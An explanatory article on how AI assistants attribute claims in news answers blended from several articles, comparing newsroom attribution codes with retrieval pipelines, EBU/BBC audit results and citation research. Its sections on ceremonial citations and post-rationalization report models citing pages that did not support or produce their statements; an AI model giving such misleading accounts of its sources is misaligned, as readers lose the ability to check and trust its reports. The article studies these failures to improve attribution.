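# Attributing AI answers that combine many news articles

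## Newsroom attribution rules and how AI assistants write news answers

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity are chatbots or search features that answer questions in their own text. When someone asks about an election or an earthquake, the assistant usually searches the web, retrieves several news articles and combines them into one blended answer. A single sentence may draw on two or three news outlets, but the reader sees continuous text with a few links. About 7% of people, and 15% of under-25s, used an assistant for news every week in 2025, according to a 48-country survey. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC, cites these figures.

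Attribution means telling the reader who is responsible for a claim, in words ("the mayor said"), by a link, or both. A claim here is the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself. Newsrooms have long had written rules on attribution, but those rules were meant for reporters who go out and gather facts by asking questions, which an assistant doesn't do. Whether the rules still work for an answer that combines several articles depends on their purpose and on how the assistant produces the answer.

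### The rules in three codes

The best-known American code belongs to the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), a membership body. It dates from 1926, it is short, and nobody can enforce it. Under the September 2014 version, journalists should identify sources clearly because the public needs as much information as possible "to judge the reliability and motivations of sources". A name alone doesn't tell most readers whether a source is in a position to know or what the source stands to gain, so reporters add a job title or mention which side of a lawsuit someone is on. The code's list of truth-seeking duties ends with "Never plagiarize. Always attribute." Journalists should also use original sources whenever possible and give access to source material where relevant.

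SPJ members approved a revised code in October 2026, with 93% voting in favour, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The revision covers source transparency, so the line about identifying sources is safest read as 2014 wording. The draft also addressed AI by making journalists responsible for their work whatever tools they used, according to an Associated Press story republished in The Free Speech Center's *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026). The drafters left out the term "AI" so that the code would not date quickly. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a Northwestern University researcher who advised them, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) that some journalists might accept having AI write up material a reporter had gathered, but that the reporter has to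 be responsible for the result. This principle applies to journalists who use AI, so it does not cover an assistant that answers a reader's question directly from news articles, with no journalist involved in writing the answer.

The *Statement of News Values and Principles* of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, is stricter. It binds AP staff, who can be dismissed for breaching it. A story must name a source for anything that "could reasonably be disputed". Reporters give the source's full name and enough detail to show why the person is credible, such as a title or an employer and, where it matters, an age or a hometown. If they quote from an email or a news release, they say so. They must vet information from the internet and credit its original source, not just the page where they found it. A long story may carry its attribution in an editor's note about the interviews and research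 behind it. Staff must also check automatically produced content thoroughly and identify its data sources.

Reuters' *Standards & Values*, part of the agency's handbook, requires journalists to clearly attribute any material they did not gather themselves, whether or not anyone might dispute it and even when it comes from a rival. Reuters says that being honest about where material came from helps customers and the public assess its reliability, and that failing to do so invites charges of plagiarism.

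This passage has the same wording in the edition that Reuters issued in April 2008, although editors have since loosened the sentences around it. In the 2008 edition, a Reuters journalist or camera was "always" the best source on a witnessed event, and a named source was "always" preferable to an unnamed one. The online version has "generally" in place of the first "always" and "in most circumstances" in place of the second. The "10 Absolutes of Reuters Journalism" are now the "10 Hallmarks".

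The AP test and the Reuters rule give different results when the writer has gathered none of the facts. A reporter back from a council meeting can write that the vote was nine to two without naming a source, because nobody will dispute it and the reporter was there. An assistant could also omit the source under the AP test, but not under the Reuters rule, because someone else attended the meeting. Someone else also gathered every other fact in the answer, so the Reuters rule, read literally, requires attribution for all of a blended answer, while the AP test requires it only for the contestable parts.

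### What attribution is for

The codes do not set out a theory of attribution, but the reasons they give for their rules sort fairly cleanly into four purposes.

One reason for attribution is to let readers judge reliability. This is the SPJ's stated reason and the first of Reuters's two, and it explains why the AP wants a source's credentials as well as the name.

Another reason to attribute is to credit whoever did the work. Credit is due even when the fact is beyond dispute and the reader doesn't care where it came from, so this reason covers more cases than the AP's test. Credit can also help the outlet that paid for the reporting, because a link can bring it readers. The EBU report cites the Financial Times, which said its search traffic had fallen by 25% to 30%, and suggests that products which put an answer first may be drawing readers away.

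Attribution also establishes who is responsible for a claim. Reuters tells its journalists to prefer named sources "because they are responsible for the information they provide", but adds that Reuters is still liable for accuracy. The source is responsible for having said something, and the outlet for having published it. If the source is unnamed, only the outlet can be held responsible. A blended AI answer disrupts this division of responsibility because readers can blame the outlets as well as the assistant, even for mistakes the outlets didn't make. In BBC research cited by the EBU, 42% of UK adults said they would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

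The last purpose is to separate the writer's claims from the source's. If a writer removes "the mayor said" from "the mayor said the bridge was safe," the claim becomes the writer's own. The Reuters rule against putting unattributed opinion in a news story and the SPJ's instruction to label advocacy and commentary both serve this purpose.

Attribution can credit a news outlet, show who is responsible for a claim, and help readers judge its reliability. These purposes need to be separated because one device seldom serves them all. Suppose an assistant writes "The bridge was safe" and links to a local paper in which the mayor said so. The link credits the paper and lets readers find the source, but the sentence asserts in the assistant's own voice something that only the mayor vouched for. If the assistant instead writes "The mayor said the bridge was safe" without a link, the mayor is clearly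 responsible for the claim, but the paper that got the interview receives no credit. Neither version helps much with reliability, for which a reader might want to know that the mayor had promised to reopen the bridge before an election.

A citation (a marker or link from part of an answer to a source page) is therefore one form of attribution, and often an incomplete one. Most AI assistants rely heavily on citations.

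### How an assistant composes a blended answer

Companies build their assistants differently and change them often, but most news answers pass through the same stages.

People's questions make poor search strings, so the language model at the centre of the assistant (a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next) first rewrites them. It may add a place or a date, or split one question into several searches. If a user has been asking about a flood and then types "is it safe to go back?", the model may search for the name of the town plus "evacuation order lifted". That wording favours articles reporting that the order has been lifted over articles reporting that it stands.

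A search engine then returns a ranked list of pages. It matches words and usually compares meanings too. To compare meanings, software turns the query and every stored text into long lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects, and picks the texts closest to the query. Neither method establishes who did the original reporting. If a publisher blocks an assistant's software or puts an article behind a paywall, the assistant may find a rewrite on an open site instead of the original. News agency stories are also harder to attribute because many sites republish them. For example, the AP story about the SPJ's draft code is also on The Free Speech Center's website, and an assistant that found it there and cited only that site would credit the centre for the AP's work.

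Long articles take time and money to process, so the next step is commonly to strip out menus and advertisements, cut each article into pieces of a few paragraphs, rank the pieces against the query and give the best ones to the model, each with a label such as a number, a headline and a web address. This step can lose attribution before the model writes anything. News stories tend to give a speaker's full name and job once, near the top, and use "she said" after that. If the article is cut between the two, the later passage attributes the statement only to "she". A cut can also separate a claim from a phrase like "according to a police statement" or from a correction at the foot of the page. Assistants that read whole articles avoid this loss.

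Then the model generates the answer, one word or piece of a word at a time. Each choice depends on the question, the passages, the text so far and what the model learned in training. Ordinary generation does not record which passage supplied which word. The model can merge two accounts of the same event into a sentence that neither outlet published. It can also include details from training, which may be out of date by the time of the question and will look like the rest of the paragraph.

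Some assistants produce citations while they write. Instructions or training lead the model to put a passage's label after a sentence, and software turns the label into a link. Because the model predicts the label like any other text, the label is probably most reliable when the sentence stays close to a single passage and least reliable when the sentence blends several. Other assistants add citations after the writing is done. A separate program compares each finished sentence with the passages and attaches the best match. It may compare them by shared words, by similarity of meaning or by having another model judge whether the passage supports the sentence. This method can link to a page that supports the sentence but played no part in producing it, or to a page on the right subject that doesn't support the sentence. A product may combine the two methods, and the more elaborate assistants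 repeat the whole cycle several times, searching again when a first draft leaves a gap.

Before writing a sentence, a reporter already has notes that link the statement to a person, whereas an AI assistant has to make or rebuild that link while writing or afterward.

In June 2025, as part of the EBU study, Radio France asked Gemini "Did Elon Musk do a Nazi salute?" The answer relied on a satirical Radio France segment, which it presented as fact. The link beside it led to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of the information in the answer. For a further claim, about Musk's appeal to extremist groups, the answer named a Wikipedia page but gave no link. Wikipedia attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled Le Monde article, so the claim could not be traced further. An outsider cannot tell which stage of the process caused these errors.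 The system may have matched the citation to the wrong source, and the satire may have lost its label when software cut the page into passages, but the same text could have arisen in other ways.

### What a reporter has and an assistant lacks

Reuters treats its own journalist or camera as generally the best source on a witnessed event, and a reporter's eyewitness account needs no attribution beyond the byline. An assistant that retrieves articles has witnessed nothing, so it can't report this way. Its information is at best second-hand, and often third-hand, because the articles themselves relay statements from spokespeople or documents.

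A reporter can also seek missing facts by asking people. Reuters tells its journalists to press sources to go on the record, to talk to all sides of a dispute and to try to disprove a story as well as prove it. It also lets them go back to a source to verify a quotation. An assistant can run another search, but this can help only when the missing fact has already been published.

Editors oversee reporters' work. At the AP, a manager must know who an anonymous source is and approve the use of the material, which is one of several special rules for unnamed sources. Staff who find a serious error must notify supervising editors. The AP then labels the correction as a correction and notifies the subscribers that published the error. An AI assistant ordinarily writes an answer once, for one reader, and no editor sees it first. If the answer is wrong, there is no later edition to carry a correction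 and no list of other people who read the same error.

Under Associated Press rules, the byline shows who wrote a story, and the dateline (the place name at its head) shows where the basic information came from. Reuters allows a byline only from a place where the writer, or the reporter whose material a desk is writing up, was present. These conventions provide much of the attribution in a story without any "according to". When a signed news story states something without naming a source, readers know by default who is responsible for the statement. They have no such default for a blended answer, because the outlet that reported the fact is not the company whose assistant wrote the sentence.

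The contrast between AI assistants and journalists is less stark when the assistants are compared with desk writers, who assemble stories from colleagues' notes and rivals' reports without leaving the building. Newsrooms have always had such writers, and their codes provide for them. The Reuters rule on rivals' material is largely a rule for this work, as is the additional-reporting line, which names the people who contributed to a story and where they were. That line does not need to show who supplied which fact, because Reuters vouches for the whole story. A list of links under a blended answer looks much the same, but the organisations it names never worked together and have not vouched for the answer.

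### The EBU and BBC study of 2025

The EBU and BBC study provides the largest body of evidence on how assistants handled news in 2025. It grew out of research the BBC published in February 2025 on its own content. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. They included the BBC, Germany's ARD, NPR in the United States and Suspilne in Ukraine.

All the broadcasters used the same 30 core questions, chosen from questions that audiences had asked, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?". They put each question to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Before each question, they added a short request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The German broadcaster DW, for instance, asked for DW sources. Journalists at the broadcasters then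 rated 2,709 answers on accuracy (including the accuracy of quotations), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context. On each criterion, they chose between no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know".

The EBU reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant issue, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The sourcing category includes claims that the cited page does not support, answers with no sources, and statements about sources that were wrong or impossible to verify, so the 31% is not a rate of false citations.

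The assistants differed a great deal:

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Each assistant supplied about a quarter of the answers, so Gemini alone accounts for more than half of the significant sourcing issues. The combined rate for the other three is about 18%. When it announced the study, the EBU concluded that AI "routinely misrepresents news content" whatever the platform. That seems fair for errors in general, since even the best of the four had a significant issue in nearly a third of its answers. The sourcing results seem more hopeful. All four assistants faced the same core questions in the same weeks, so the gap between 15% and 72% probably has more to do with how the companies built their products than with any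 limit on what an assistant can do.

Answer quality also varied by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers on the Myanmar death toll had a significant issue, as did 48% of those on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, compared with 9% of those on how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did badly on fast-moving stories and disputed judgements, where people most need several articles at once.

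Some features of the design limit how far the figures generalise. The prefix made rating easier, because journalists know their own output, but few ordinary users would type it. It steered the assistants towards one outlet, whereas a blended answer normally draws on several, and it may have led them to mention a broadcaster whose articles they had not found. These effects could have raised or lowered the figures. The raters also worked for organisations with a stake in the outcome, since the EBU uses the study to call for more control over publishers' content and for attention from regulators. Their ratings may still be sound, but a neutral panel could have distinguished "some" from "significant" differently.

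The companies have since replaced the models that the broadcasters tested. On the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The percentages describe the middle of 2025, and later audits give different ones. The kinds of error will probably change less than the rates, because they result from how assistants retrieve, cut up and recombine articles.

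The journalists rated whole answers, so an answer with one unsupported sentence could receive the same mark for sourcing as an answer with ten. Longer answers also had more chances to fail. The ratings therefore show what share of answers went wrong, but not what share of claims did.

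## Dividing an answer into claims and citing each one

To measure what share of an answer's claims are wrong, someone first has to divide the answer into claims. The division also affects where the citations should go, because a link helps readers only if they can tell which statement it supports.

### A warehouse fire in five articles

Suppose a warehouse burns down on a Monday and five articles about it appear over two days.

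| Article | Outlet and time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A | News agency, Monday noon | Police say two people are dead. The fire chief says, "We have no sign so far that this was deliberate." |
| B | Regional paper | A reprint of A |
| C | National daily, Monday evening | A hospital says three people are dead. A union official says the sprinklers had been off since March. |
| D | Business site, Tuesday | Repeats C on the sprinklers and adds an insurer's estimate of a $40 million loss |
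| E | News agency, later on Tuesday | The city says four people are dead. The owner denies the sprinkler claim. |

On Tuesday night a user asks an AI assistant what happened. The assistant retrieves all five articles and writes:

> A warehouse burned on Monday, and four people died. The fire chief ruled out arson. Several outlets report that the sprinklers had been off since March, but the owner denies it. An insurer puts the loss at $40 million. The death toll doubled as crews searched, and the failed sprinklers made the fire deadlier.

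These five sentences contain eight claims, to which the assistant has attached ten citations.

| | Claim | Articles cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A warehouse burned on Monday. | A |
| 2 | Four people died in the fire. | A, E |
| 3 | The fire chief ruled out arson. | A |
| 4 | Several outlets report that the warehouse's sprinklers had been off since March. | C, D |
| 5 | The warehouse's owner denies that the sprinklers had been off. | E |
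| 6 | An insurer puts the loss at $40 million. | D |
| 7 | The death toll doubled as crews searched. | A, E |
| 8 | The failed sprinklers made the fire deadlier. | none |

Several of the answer's eight claims are faulty, even though seven have a citation and every cited article exists and is about the fire.

### Splitting sentences into claims

Most of the cuts in the warehouse answer fall at an "and" or a "but", because one half of such a sentence can be false while the other half is true. In one real case, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator. ChatGPT wrote that a Yle reporter had described Orbán restricting media freedom and weakening the independence of the judiciary. According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), a catalogue of errors that accompanies the EBU study, the reporter's article did not discuss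 the judiciary's independence. Someone checking the sentence as a whole could easily miss this error, but would find it by checking the claim about the judiciary separately.

Each piece also has to make sense without the text around it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a standalone proposition as a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once a time has been specified. "He was 25 years old" doesn't meet the definition because a reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't meet it either, because it leaves out when he was 25. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" does.

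Turning the first version into the last means rewriting the sentence so that it keeps its meaning but makes sense without the text before it. Linguists call the result an explicature. In the warehouse answer, "the owner denies it" needs rewriting because "it" could mean the reports, the date or the whole sprinkler issue. Claim 5 in the table is the rewritten version.

Checking a claim against its source is unreliable unless the claim is first understandable on its own. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whether they could understand generated text before showing them its source, because annotators who could see the source tended to be forgiving and could use it to fill gaps in the text. In one test on 200 conversational questions, annotators could interpret only 43% of the outputs from a small language model. Of those, 82.6% were fully supported by the source, so most of the model's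 failures were found before annotators saw the source.

A checker has to read a claim as of the time the assistant wrote it, especially in news, where the facts reported can change within a day. If the latest death count was three on Monday evening and four on Tuesday night, "Four people died" is a fair report only from the later time.

A system can also divide an answer too finely. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model attached a citation to the single word "tallest" in a sentence about emperor penguins. The reader has to reconstruct the claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world before checking it. Dividing a sentence can also remove the speaker. "An insurer puts the loss at $40 million" is a claim about what an insurer estimated, and if a checker trims it to "the loss was $40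 million", D no longer supports it.

An answer can be divided into claims in more than one way. A stricter editor might split claim 7 in two, with one claim that the toll doubled and another that crews were searching. Two people checking the same answer should agree on the division before they compare results. Otherwise, their percentages can differ only because they divided the answer differently.

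### What counts as support

Rashkin and colleagues propose testing a claim by putting "According to" and the source in front of it, then asking whether a reader of the source would agree with the resulting sentence. They call a statement that passes "Attributable to Identified Sources", or AIS.

In the formal version, a system supplies a statement *s* and a set of passages *P* from a larger collection such as the web. The statement must be understandable in its context, and its explicature (its meaning once that context is filled in) must be a standalone proposition, which rules out questions. The statement is attributable to *P* if a "generic hearer" would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence, interpreting *s* as of the time the system produced it.

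Claim 3 in the warehouse answer fails. A reader of A wouldn't accept "According to A, the fire chief ruled out arson," because a chief who has seen no sign of arson by noon on the first day hasn't ruled it out. Annotators in the AIS study had instructions to fail any output that changed even slight details or lacked important context, and this change is more than slight. E supports claim 2, but A doesn't, because the police in A count two dead. The claim is therefore supported, but one of its two citations is wrong.

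Passing the test doesn't make a claim true. "According to C, a union official says that the sprinklers had been off since March" passes whether or not the sprinklers were off. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether claims are true and leave the quality of sources to other measures. If the articles were wrong, an answer could be wrong throughout even though they supported every claim in it.

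Even careful people sometimes disagree about whether a source supports a statement, because they bring different background knowledge. The AIS study therefore used five annotators per example and reported the majority view. Each annotator gave a single yes or no for the whole output, on the grounds that one unsupported part makes the whole unsupported. This keeps the job manageable, but the warehouse answer would get a "no" with no indication of which claims caused it.

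#### When two articles support a claim only together

The set *P* may contain passages from several pages, so it can support claims that no single page supports. In one example from the AIS paper, about the *Lord of the Rings* films, the source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the full trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to accept the claim a reader must also know that the trilogy consists of those three films and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions, which the source specifies only for the first.

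Claim 7 has the same structure. Police had counted two dead in A and the city counted four in E, so the toll doubled, although neither article reports a doubling. Here too there is an assumption in the arithmetic, namely that the police and the city were counting the same thing. (The words "as crews searched" are a different matter, because neither article connects the rise to a search.)

A reader can't tell from a pair of citation markers how each article relates to the claim. Claims 2 and 7 both cite A and E. The doubling (claim 7) can be checked only by reading both articles. For the four deaths (claim 2), E is enough and A contradicts the claim. A reader who opens only A will wrongly conclude that the doubling is unsupported, and one who opens only E will miss the bad citation on claim 2.

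The assistant can avoid the problem by writing out the parts: "Police counted two dead on Monday, and the city counted four on Tuesday." Each half now has one source that supports it alone, and the reader can add the numbers. The extra words seem reasonable when the claim is a death toll. For a total built from 20 numbers, a short note on how the assistant reached the sum would probably be better.

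### Which claims need a source

AP's published standard on attribution covers disputable facts that its staff did not witness, gather or confirm. An assistant does none of these things, so under that standard it can leave a sentence unsourced only if the facts in it are not disputable.

Under that test, almost every claim in the warehouse answer needs a citation. Claim 1 could go without one, because nobody will dispute that a warehouse burned on Monday. The death toll needs one because it has changed twice in two days. The remaining claims need them because they concern a cause, someone's responsibility or an amount of money, or rely on what someone said. News answers in general are probably similar, because facts that nobody disputes are often not newsworthy.

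Whether a claim looks disputable also depends on which articles the assistant found. Only E includes the owner's denial. If the search had returned only A to D, the sprinkler claim would have appeared in two articles with no contradiction. It is safer to judge by the type of claim, so casualty figures, causes, blame and money should have a source even when all the retrieved articles agree.

#### Türkiye and the common-knowledge exception

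One objection to citing every claim is that some facts are too well known to need a source. Gemini gave this reason in the EBU study when the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Türkiye was in the EU and requested NOS sources where possible. Gemini answered without a link, saying that EU membership status was "a fundamental fact that is widely known" and did not need one. The EBU report treats the reply as a case of over-confidence and inaccuracy.

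Gemini's argument is decent on the newsroom rules alone. No reasonable person disputes that Türkiye was a candidate for membership and not a member, so an AP reporter could have written that without attributing it to anyone. Under AP's *Statement of News Values and Principles*, staff should state obvious or well-known information as fact rather than attribute it to anonymous sources. That rule is narrower than Gemini's argument, because its purpose is to stop reporters from presenting common knowledge as a tip from an insider.

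The exception works less well for an assistant, because the person asking evidently doesn't know the fact or wants to confirm it. Türkiye's status would be background in a newspaper article about trade, but it was the whole point of the answer to NOS, and the user had asked for a source.

An assistant is also a poor judge of what everyone knows, because well-known facts change. In May 2025 Yle's Swedish-language service asked ChatGPT who the Pope was. It named Francis, who had died, although the page it cited had the correct answer. Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join, but Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the number to 32. Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist list both errors. Copilot linked to its source, a CBC story from 2023, so a reader could see why the number was out of date.

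The Türkiye question was among the six that caused the fewest problems in the EBU study, but 18% of the answers to it still had a significant issue other than sourcing. One ChatGPT answer linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article on EU enlargement goals for 2040.

The common-knowledge exception can therefore cover background facts that the user didn't ask about, such as Türkiye's border with Greece, but it shouldn't cover the sentence that answers the question. Wallat and colleagues reach a similar view from an example in which someone asks how long the character Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The model replied that in the novel *The Choice*, Gabby is in a coma for three months. It attached two citations to "novel" and three to the title, which the user had supplied, but none to "three months".

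### Where to put the citations

A citation can cover a whole answer, a paragraph, a sentence or a single claim, and some systems also show the passage that backs the claim. The finer levels let a reader check more, but they add markers and text to the answer. The table applies each level to the warehouse answer. Its third column gives the maximum number of times a thorough reader would have to compare a claim with an article.

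| Level | Markers | Comparisons | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| List at the end | 4 | 32 | That the articles exist and are about the fire |
| Paragraph | 4 | 32 | The same, because this answer is one paragraph; a longer answer would narrow the search |
| Sentence | 9 | 16 | Whether the articles back the sentence, without knowing which article backs which half |
| Claim | 10 | 10 | Each claim against its own articles; a claim with no source is visible |
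| Highlighted passage | 10, plus the passages | 10, with short passages | The wording of the claim against the wording of the source |

With a list at the end (document-level citation), the reader sees links to A, C, D and E, all real news articles about the right fire. The list doesn't show that the assistant used A to back a toll of four, or that "ruled out arson" comes from a chief who had seen no sign of it so far. It also makes "several outlets" look plausible, although D took the sprinkler claim from C and both versions come from one union official. Claim 8 has no source, but the list appears to cover it too. The reader would have to read all four articles in full to discover this.

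When CBC asked Perplexity how long Vladimir Putin had been president, the answer named five of Putin's children without citing a source. CBC's evaluator pointed out that information about Putin's family is never public apart from rumour and speculation, and that readers might think the names came from CBC because the answer cited CBC later on.

Citing by sentence solves part of the problem, but it would be misleading in the last sentence of the warehouse answer. Citations to A and E would appear at the end of "The death toll doubled as crews searched, and the failed sprinklers made the fire deadlier." They support only the first half but would appear to support both. Claim-level citation would put them after "searched" and show no citation after "deadlier".

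This improvement requires one extra marker, ten instead of nine. When an answer blends several articles, citing each sentence already produces much of the clutter that people associate with citing each claim. Citing each claim does put some markers in the middle of a sentence, which makes it slower to read. If each sentence in an answer came from one article, the two methods would often give identical citations.

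Showing the source passage beside the claim helps readers check it most. If "We have no sign so far that this was deliberate" appeared beside "The fire chief ruled out arson", most readers would see the mismatch without opening A. The passages take up room, however, and how to display them is a separate design problem. A short extract can also leave out a qualification. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, but according to the source, only 29 of the 219 had enough data to judge. An extract with the 25 and the 219 but not the 29 would have seemed to confirm the error.

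News agencies mostly attribute information at close to the sentence level. AP asks writers to put the attribution in the same sentence as the first reference to the information, just before or after it. If later paragraphs give more details from the same source, the writer repeats the attribution unless the context makes the source perfectly clear. A reporter can therefore use one "police said" for several claims if no reader could mistake their source.

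AP allows a single editor's note on a long story, so even a respected newsroom doesn't always attribute claim by claim. But this is a weak defence of source lists, because an editor's note describes how the journalists obtained their information, which a list of links doesn't, and it comes from an organisation that vouches for the whole story.

For most news answers, the best default seems to be citing each claim and also showing the source passage for quotations and for the claims most likely to cause harm if wrong. A list of sources at the end may still be useful as further reading, if the assistant labels it that way.

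### Too many citations

An assistant can cite each claim and still produce a cluttered answer. When the BBC asked Gemini whether to worry about bird flu, the answer listed 11 symptoms, each with its own citation. The list cited eight different pages, bringing the answer's total to 20 sources. Most of the pages came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), an American health agency. Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist say that one CDC page covered all the main symptoms. They add that a page from Britain's National Health Service would have suited a British reader better, though it covered only six.

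Each symptom is a separate claim, so Gemini cited at the right level, but it chose its pages badly. A reader has to open eight pages to check the list when one would do, and most people will probably open none. Gemini could have supported the same claims by introducing the list with "According to the CDC" and giving one link. AP's rule about restating attribution also supports this approach, since nobody reading such a list could mistake where its items came from.

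Other citations have no connection to the text. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Perplexity how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, it got 19 links, but the answer referred to only three of them. A VRT question about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico produced nine links, and the answer again referred to three. The other six included articles on abolishing first-class train seats, on power plants in the Netherlands and on a mumps outbreak in 2012.

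Yle's journalists called some references "ceremonial citations" because they make an answer look thoroughly researched but don't support its claims. These citations can mislead readers, who are likely to trust an answer more when it cites many sources. Broadcasters in the EBU study likewise thought long source lists could create a false impression of quality.

Researchers have the same trouble deciding which links to count. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* that IPPR, a British think tank, analysed more than 2,500 links from four AI tools in late 2025 to see which news outlets they favoured. IPPR counted only citations within the text, because links at the bottom might not have fed into the answer. Surplus citations can also distort quality scores. Wallat and colleagues warn that low-value citations, like those on the title of *The Choice*, which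 are correct but tell the user nothing, can heavily skew averages over all citations.

The opposite fault was more common in at least one product. In the EBU study, 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. A company that trims surplus citations should therefore start with those that support no claim or repeat another source, and keep any citation that is the only support for its claim.

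### The source that supports a claim and the source the model used

A citation can be correct and still misrepresent where a sentence came from. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, distinguish three things a citation might establish: that a source is present, that it supports the claim, and that the model relied on it. The AIS test checks for support but can't show reliance, because a model may have learned the fact in training and then looked for a page that supports it.

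Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Germany. A model has two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is correct and also "faithful", meaning that the cited document helped cause the statement. If the model answers from memory and then cites the first document because it agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, though the reader sees the same answer. If the model answers from memory and cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is wrong.

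They call it "post-rationalization" when a model attaches sources to an answer it already had. They tested for it in Command R+, which the company Cohere had trained specifically to answer from documents. The model answered questions using five Wikipedia passages and cited them. The researchers then took a short phrase it had cited, usually two to four word-pieces long, pasted it into a different passage and ran the question again. A model that cites what it used should ignore a stray phrase such as "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated text.

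Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant to the question but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages measure how often a planted phrase could lead the model to cite a passage under conditions designed to produce such citations. The 57% is sometimes quoted as the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, which it does not measure.

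Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test and added a missing control, in which they ran the question without the planted phrase to see how often the model would have cited the passage anyway. The control mattered a great deal for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. When they counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited such passages 79% to 90% of the time with the phrase planted and 100% of the time without it, so planting did not raise the rate. That makes the 55% in the earlier study the hardest of its figures to interpret.

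For relevant but uncited passages, the effect remained after the control. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web text. In one case, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. The lower rates don't show that models have improved since 2024, because the two studies used different models and scored the results differently.

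Neither study used breaking news, so the results may not fully carry over. A model can't have learned about yesterday's warehouse fire in training, so it has to get the story from the articles, though background facts, such as when the warehouse opened, could still come from training. But several of the articles will have nearly the same wording, so matching by shared words can pick the wrong one.

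How much this matters depends on what the citation is for. A reader who wants to check claim 1 only needs a page that supports it, regardless of whether the model worked from A or E. But if the citation is meant to give credit, an outlet whose article supplied the sentence has reason to complain when the link goes to another outlet. Even so, the source the model used isn't always the one that deserves the credit. If the assistant took the fire chief's remark from B and cited A, the citation would be unfaithful by the research definition, but it would credit the agency that did the reporting.

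#### Attaching citations while writing

How a system attaches citations affects how likely they are to reflect the documents it actually used. Wallat and colleagues regard citations added after the answer is finished as unfaithful by design, because they don't reflect how the model reached its answer. Citations produced during writing may be faithful, but they aren't guaranteed to be. Command R+ produces its citations during writing, but its last step still looks like adding them afterward. It predicts which documents are relevant, then which to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them. Other systems plan the answer first, which allows finer citations.

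More recent systems alternate between searching and writing. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all from 2025, learn to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and gets a reward when the final one is right. Khan and Bhuyan compared all three with the original model they were trained from, giving every model the same five passages. Search-R1 and ReSearch cited sources no more faithfully overall than the original model, and R-Search did slightly worse. The experiment could have missed a change of a couple of percentage points but would almost certainly have detected a change of seven. Since the reward depended only on the answer, Khan and Bhuyan suggest including citation in the reward.

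How a model cites its sources also depends on the instructions a company gives it. Khan and Bhuyan told their models to end every sentence with exactly one citation and to reply "I don't know" if the passages weren't enough. The one-citation rule simplified the experiment because each sentence had only one citation to test. It would work badly for a news assistant, because a sentence that needs two articles, such as the one on the doubled death toll, could not cite both.

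#### Pages that the assistant read but did not cite

An assistant can also read a page and never cite it. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, measured this gap in about 14,000 answers that 11 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave to real users' questions in March and April 2025. They subtracted the number of pages each model cited from the number of different pages in its search log.

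Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten pages and cited a median of five. The Gemini models visited a median of four and cited a median of zero, and 92% of their answers had no clickable citation. After adjusting for topic and length, Strauss and colleagues estimate that a typical answer from either company left about three relevant pages uncited. OpenAI's GPT-4o models had almost no gap, but the researchers doubt that this reflects better practice. About 7% of the links in those models' answers did not appear in their search logs, which suggests that the logs left out some pages the models had read.

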